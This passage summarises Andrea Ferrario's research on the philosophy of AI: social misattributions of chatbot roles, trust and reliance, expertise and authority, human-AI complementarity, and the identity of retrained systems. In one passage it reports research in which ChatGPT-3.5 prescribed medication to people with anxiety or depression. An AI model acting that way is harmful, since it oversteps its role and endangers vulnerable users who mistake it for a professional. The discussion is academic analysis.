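Users may mistakenly treat a chatbot as an expert. *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (2024), which Ferrario wrote with Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini of IDSIA in Lugano, analyses this mistake. The paper distinguishes an LLM's technical function, which is to compose text by computing probabilities for the next word or part of a word, from its social functions, which also depend on the norms that govern its use. In role-play, one of these social functions, people give the model a role, such as psychiatrist, which comes with expectations about what it will do. They also give it a persona, the personality it presents in conversation, such as curious or polite.

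A social misattribution occurs when a user assigns a system a role or persona that does not fit it. The main example is a person with depression who treats a chatbot designed only to provide therapeutic support as a "digital psychiatrist". Ferrario and colleagues argue that the chatbot cannot fill this role because it lacks psychiatric expertise, cannot prescribe medication and follows no professional code. They don't think programming in a few rules, such as rules about confidentiality, amounts to following one. After some good conversations, the user also comes to see the chatbot as empathetic and caring, and expects it to understand their feelings and want to help.

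Users who hold these beliefs may follow dangerous advice or become easier to manipulate emotionally. Ferrario and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT-3.5 prescribed medication to people with anxiety or depression. They call trust unwarranted when the system's capabilities don't support it. In terms of the incremental model, the user's reflective trust rests on a false belief.

The argument about the role is stronger than the one about the persona, because improving a model would not by itself give it a licence to prescribe or a profession to answer to. The paper claims that an LLM can simulate being concise or accurate but cannot "genuinely" simulate empathy, because that requires understanding the user's psychology and circumstances. Yet it also warns that LLMs are unusually good at expressing empathy. The two claims are compatible if "genuinely" means that the chatbot would have to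 understand the user, but then the objection is to a lack of real empathy rather than to a poor simulation. If it means reliably behaving as an empathetic person would, researchers could test the claim, and the results might differ between models.

As a remedy, the paper extends Social Transparency, a framework by Upol Ehsan and colleagues for explaining the context in which people use an AI system. The framework asks who did what with the system, when and why. Ferrario and colleagues add a "which" question: which roles and personas are justified for this system, and which ones is the user assigning to it? They outline two ways to help answer it:

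- The organisation behind the chatbot publishes a catalogue of appropriate and inappropriate roles and personas, with examples.
- Software looks for signs of misattribution during the conversation and warns the user when the risk passes a threshold.

A warning could appear when the person with depression asks the chatbot whether to stop taking their tablets, by which time they might have forgotten a disclaimer shown at the start of the conversation. The paper proposes testing whether such warnings work better than fixed disclaimers. A test should also measure the drawbacks, because the software would have to analyse very private conversations, and a badly timed warning could feel like a rejection to someone in distress.

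In 2025 the three published "Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models" at a conference on AI, ethics and society. According to PhilPeople, the paper develops the idea into a typology of risky phenomena and draws on classical theories of social identity. It also proposes frictional design, which makes an interaction slightly less smooth so that users stop and think.

### What the research on humanlike chatbots lacks

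Social misattribution is one form of anthropomorphisation, which means attributing human qualities to non-human things. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) conducted a scoping review of the ethical literature on anthropomorphising LLM-based chatbots. In October 2025 they searched five bibliographic databases and three preprint repositories and found 910 records. After removing 291 duplicates and screening the rest, they included 22 studies, 17 of them from 2025.

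The studies mostly define anthropomorphisation as people attributing human characteristics, mental states or emotions to a system. This distinguishes it from the cues that encourage it, such as a name, a typing indicator or the words "I feel". There is less agreement on why people do it. Twelve of the 22 studies give no theoretical basis, and seven rely on a psychological account by Nicholas Epley and colleagues. In that account, people see human traits in things because knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, because they want to make sense of what they encounter, or because they want company.

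The literature covers the risks of humanlike design much more than its benefits, but it doesn't justify rejecting such design in general. Ferrario and colleagues find that the concern depends on what a humanlike feature leads people to expect. A friendly tone that makes software easier to use may be harmless, but a chatbot that presents itself as a therapist or a partner is more troubling, because people expect care or loyalty from someone in that role.

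Only six of the 22 studies are empirical. The review finds little research that links particular cues to measured effects on users, and those effects to design decisions. It calls for studies that follow people over time. Researchers could compare a version of the mental-health chatbot that says "I understand how you feel" with one that does not, and record over a year how much people rely on each and when they seek professional help. The review includes Ferrario's own 2025 paper among those that leave unclear what their proposed remedies consist of and how to test them.

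Some of the missing evidence may be in studies that the review excluded because they had no explicit ethical analysis. Ferrario and colleagues discuss Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments, which found that humanlike cues have a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust. That effect could help or harm users, depending on whether the chatbot deserves the extra trust.

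Ferrario has also begun to consider AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. "Expanding HCXAI in the Age of AI Agents", a 2025 workshop paper on human-centred explainable AI, proposes studying the user together with the agent and the digital resources involved, according to PhilPeople. If the mental-health chatbot could also order medication from an online pharmacy, a user who mistook it for a psychiatrist might take the wrong drug without a doctor seeing the order.

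## Expertise, reliance and identity, and his present role

Some AI systems are more accurate than the people who use them. Some scholars conclude that such systems can have expertise and authority over humans, who would then have a duty to rely on their predictions. Ferrario argues against this view in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), which he wrote with Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, his co-authors on social misattribution. An earlier version appeared as a working paper in September 2023.

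### Accuracy without expertise

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine start from virtue epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge that considers a knower's abilities and character as well as whether their beliefs are true. On the accounts they use, an expert needs understanding and certain intellectual abilities. They argue that AI systems lack both, even when their predictions are accurate. According to *New Publication*, an announcement by Ferrario's Zurich institute, IBME, AI can have only weak authority, and only in some contexts.

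A doctor may have good reason to defer to a system that is not an expert. Suppose she misreads 10 per cent of chest X-rays when looking for pneumonia, the system misreads 5 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 X-rays, they will disagree on about 140. The system will be right on about 95 of these and the doctor on about 45. If she can't tell which are which, she does best to follow the system every time, even if it understands nothing about lungs.

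Other philosophers have focused on authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities because they are demonstrably reliable and superior to their users. He also examines a strong form of deference in which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. AI need not be an expert for that to be true, so an argument that it lacks expertise does not refute the claim.

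Ferrario and his co-authors would give full authority to the doctor and the system together. They argue that a person who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can become both an expert and an authority. In the example, the doctor would have to recognise some of the 45 X-rays on which she is right and the system is wrong. If she spotted 20 of them and otherwise followed the system, the pair would misread 30 X-rays in 1,000, compared with 50 for the system alone.

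### When confidence in a system is justified

Before a doctor follows an AI system's advice, she needs some idea of whether the system is trustworthy. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024), Ferrario asks when such an opinion is justified. He treats it as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, because trustworthiness has several components and people are rarely certain about all of them. The doctor may be confident that the system will not crash but doubt its accuracy.

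Ferrario calls a credence vindicated if it equals the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. To give that probability a meaning, he imagines many copies of one system in different hospitals, and a minimum level of trustworthiness set by the designers. If a copy has an 80 per cent chance of still being above that level, a credence of 0.8 is vindicated. But a doctor who chose 0.8 because she liked the manufacturer's logo would be right only by luck, and her credence would not be justified. A justified credence has to come from a reliable way of assessing the system, meaning one that tends to produce credences within some margin ε of the objective probability. Ferrario takes this theory from the philosopher Weng Hong Tang and applies it to AI.

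He also proposes a way to measure the reliability of an assessment process. If r is the objective probability, each credence c gets a score, such as 1 − |c − r|. The reliability is the average score divided by 1 + ε. Suppose r is 0.8 and three doctors have credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average score is about 0.87, which gives a reliability of 0.79 if ε is 0.1. But the formula doesn't quite fit the definition. If ε is 0.3, all three credences are within ε of r instead of two, yet the reliability falls to 0.67.

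A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows r. Ferrario suggests modelling it from the system's history, such as past malfunctions and how often developers have retrained it. Its value also depends on which copies one groups together. A system might work well across a country but badly in hospitals with many elderly patients, and a doctor in such a hospital would need the figure for hospitals like hers. Ferrario says his account shares the limitations of other theories of this type and does not try to remove them.

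Ferrario also distinguishes his account from computational reliabilism, the view of Durán and Jongsma that he had commented on in 2022. Their view requires the algorithm to be reliable, whereas his requires the user to have a reliable way of judging the system. He proposes experiments in which some participants use a stable system and others use one that deteriorates slowly or quickly, to find out how well their confidence tracks the change.

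### Trust as a degree of reliance

Ferrario opens *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that December, by calling it "somewhat disheartening" that people are still arguing about reliance and trust in AI. He begins instead with what people expect when they rely on an AI system:

- Appropriate reliance: they follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong.
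- Efficiency: they do this without wasting time, effort or information.
- Objective reasons: they rely on the system because of what it can actually do, which Ferrario calls calibration.

His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob is good at telling when to follow the system, so his reliance is appropriate. But he keeps consulting its documentation, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with much less effort. Ferrario treats trust as a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is, so his account implies that, other things being equal, they trust the system more than Bob does.

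Bob's trust can grow when he checks less or when he becomes more confident that the system will be right. His confidence can grow even if hospital rules require certain checks. It seems odd to call this efficiency, since Bob spends as long on each X-ray as before. Ferrario answers that Bob now manages the information he has gathered more efficiently. But then trust combines saved effort with confidence, and these can move in opposite directions, for instance when a doctor under pressure checks less and worries more.

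The paper does not cite the incremental model of 2020. It keeps that model's opposition between trust and monitoring, and its claim that people can trust machines, but it revises what trust is. Under the 2020 model, a doctor who insists on checking every result and has no opinion of the system relies on it without trusting it. Under the new account she trusts it a little, because "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust". The 2020 model also treated the belief that a system is trustworthy as a separate layer of trust. Trust is now a single quantity, which increases with confidence in the system. Ferrario and his co-authors had already made most of this change in their 2023 theory of trust as a quantity, and he credits Mariarosaria Taddeo with the underlying idea. In 2025 he adds a reason for adopting it, based on the three expectations.

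In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi of Delft University of Technology describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. They keep this formula, which Ferrario wants to abandon, although they think such expectations seem out of place with an algorithm, much as Baier said of the stool. They find notable shortcomings in current attempts to develop an account of trust that fits AI, but also compelling arguments. They classify Ferrario's work from 2020 and 2021 as a "rational choice account", in which trusting AI means relying on it without monitoring it.

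Ferrario accepts that motives and moral commitments can explain why people trust, but he doesn't use them to define trust. Critics who think trust must involve the possibility of betrayal will say he is defining something else, and Ferrario expects some scholars to remain unconvinced. Bob's hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute to find out whether a new feature helps its doctors. It can count how often they follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. The part of the theory for measuring trust is less ready for use because nobody has yet validated it systematically.

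### Complementarity as evidence

Durán and Ferrario could therefore work together without agreeing on a definition of trust. With Facchini, they wrote *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Complementarity is the case in which a human helped by an AI system predicts better than either does alone. If L is the error on the same set of cases, the test is

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

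The doctor who spots 20 of the system's mistakes passes, because she would misread 100 X-rays in 1,000 and the system 50, but together they misread 30. An untrained student who would misread 450 and a bad system that would misread 400 also pass if together they misread 390, although they are still wrong about 39 per cent of the X-rays. No team that uses a perfect system can pass, because no team can make fewer than zero errors.

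Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. Teams did clearly worse than that on prediction tasks, but better on creative tasks such as making images. Such complementarity may become even rarer as AI systems improve, because people will have fewer errors to correct.

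The test also requires the right answers, which nobody has when a patient is waiting for a diagnosis. Ferrario and colleagues therefore use past results as evidence about the present case. They treat the doctor, the system and a fixed procedure for combining their judgements as a single process, much like the hybrid agent of 2024. Under computational reliabilism, the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if that process is reliable. They argue that a record of complementarity supports this, because it indicates that the doctor or the system alone would have been less reliable.

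It is only one kind of evidence, as the student and the perfect system show. Ferrario and colleagues also ask whether performance is stable and holds up for different groups of patients, whether the prediction task makes medical sense, and whether the hospital trains its staff and monitors results. Ferrario now adopts computational reliabilism, which he had distinguished from his own account in 2024, but he includes the human in the process that has to be reliable.

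The argument may still give complementarity too much weight. If a patient knows that the team misreads 30 X-rays in 1,000, learning that the system alone would misread 50 does not make the diagnosis any more likely to be right. The comparison matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether the doctor's time is well spent.

Ferrario and colleagues have a formula for that decision. They subtract the cost of the interaction, c, from the reduction in error, Δ, using an exchange rate λ that the institution has to choose and justify:

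net gain = Δ − λc.

The doctor's help prevents 20 errors in 1,000 X-rays. If it takes 50 hours and the hospital requires at least one prevented error for every two hours, λ is 0.5 and the net gain is 20 − 25 = −5, so her help is not worth the time. At 30 hours the net gain would be +5. One of the paper's own examples is Clarice, a forensic examiner who compares voices using a reliable tool. She and the tool usually agree, and the time she spends on small improvements delays investigations and court hearings.

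### When a retrained system is a new one

Past results are good evidence only if the system is still the same, and developers keep retraining their systems. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offers criteria for deciding this. He builds on the work of Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify artefacts by what they are for and how they work, so that an artefact can remain the same when its parts change. For AI systems, Ferrario uses three features:

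- Function: the technical task, such as sorting patients by urgency.
- Trustworthiness profile: the commitments that the system has to keep, such as accuracy above 90 per cent.
- Trustworthiness level: a number for how well it is keeping them overall at a given time.

A system persists from one time to another if and only if all three are the same at both times. Two systems are identical at a given time if they match in all three, even if they run on different models. Ferrario gives the example of two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse, and adds that the management, which knows what each machine costs, finds it hard to accept that the two are identical.

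The level is meant to stay the same despite small changes. In Ferrario's simplest example, it is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 below that. A fall from 96 to 92 per cent makes no difference, but a fall from 92 to 88 ends the system's existence and, oddly, a rise from 88 to 92 does too.

His treatment of repairs is harder to follow. In one case, a bug makes a fitness app deteriorate, and engineers restore its original level by replacing its model. Ferrario concludes that this is a new app, and compares such cases to a watch taken apart and put together again. But the function, profile and level are the same as before the bug, so by the formula it is the old app. He says that the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times, but the formula does not include this condition.

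In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) applies the criteria to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. It also adds counterfactual explanations of the results and fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups. The hospital's engineers also make changes during this time. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

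The system still sorts patients into two groups, so its function has not changed. However, fairness constraints and explanations are new commitments that change its profile. Unless the original documentation provided for them, this change is enough to make it a new system. Ferrario adds that the retraining probably reflects a lower trustworthiness level. He mentions a drop in accuracy, although he describes accuracy as stable in his account of the case, but his verdict does not depend on this point.

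The answer under the EU AI Act could be different. The Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market, and a new one after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act. The triage system has kept its purpose, so the legal question is whether the unplanned changes affect compliance. A new commitment could make a system new by Ferrario's criteria without affecting its compliance.

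He also points out that the Act has no test for whether two high-risk systems are the same at a given time. The provider has sold the triage system to twelve institutions in the country. If one hospital's copy has changed, regulators need to know whether a fault found there is a reason to act at the other eleven. Ferrario recommends that providers report profiles and levels in a standard form. He prefers an overall level to separate alarms for each property, so that a small dip in one does not trigger a reassessment. But a system could then become less fair to older patients and keep its overall level because it does well in other respects.

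Ferrario had already written about EU law in "Regulating the undefined", published in 2025 with Michele Loi and Matteo Fabbri. It deals with systemic risks in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other digital services, and has an appendix on the AI Act.

### Present role

Ferrario's paper on the AI Act, which he described as accepted for a conference in June 2026, lists his affiliations as the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, IDSIA at SUPSI, and ETH Zurich. The 2026 paper on complementarity lists the same three. Neither gives his current position at ETH.

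Ferrario leads "Epistemology and Ethics of AI" at IDSIA, one of five research lines in the institute's area on responsible AI and society. Facchini leads another, on AI, creativity and the humanities. Ferrario's line covers the epistemic status of machine-learning systems, the foundations of explainable AI, and why users treat AI systems as authorities, rightly or wrongly.
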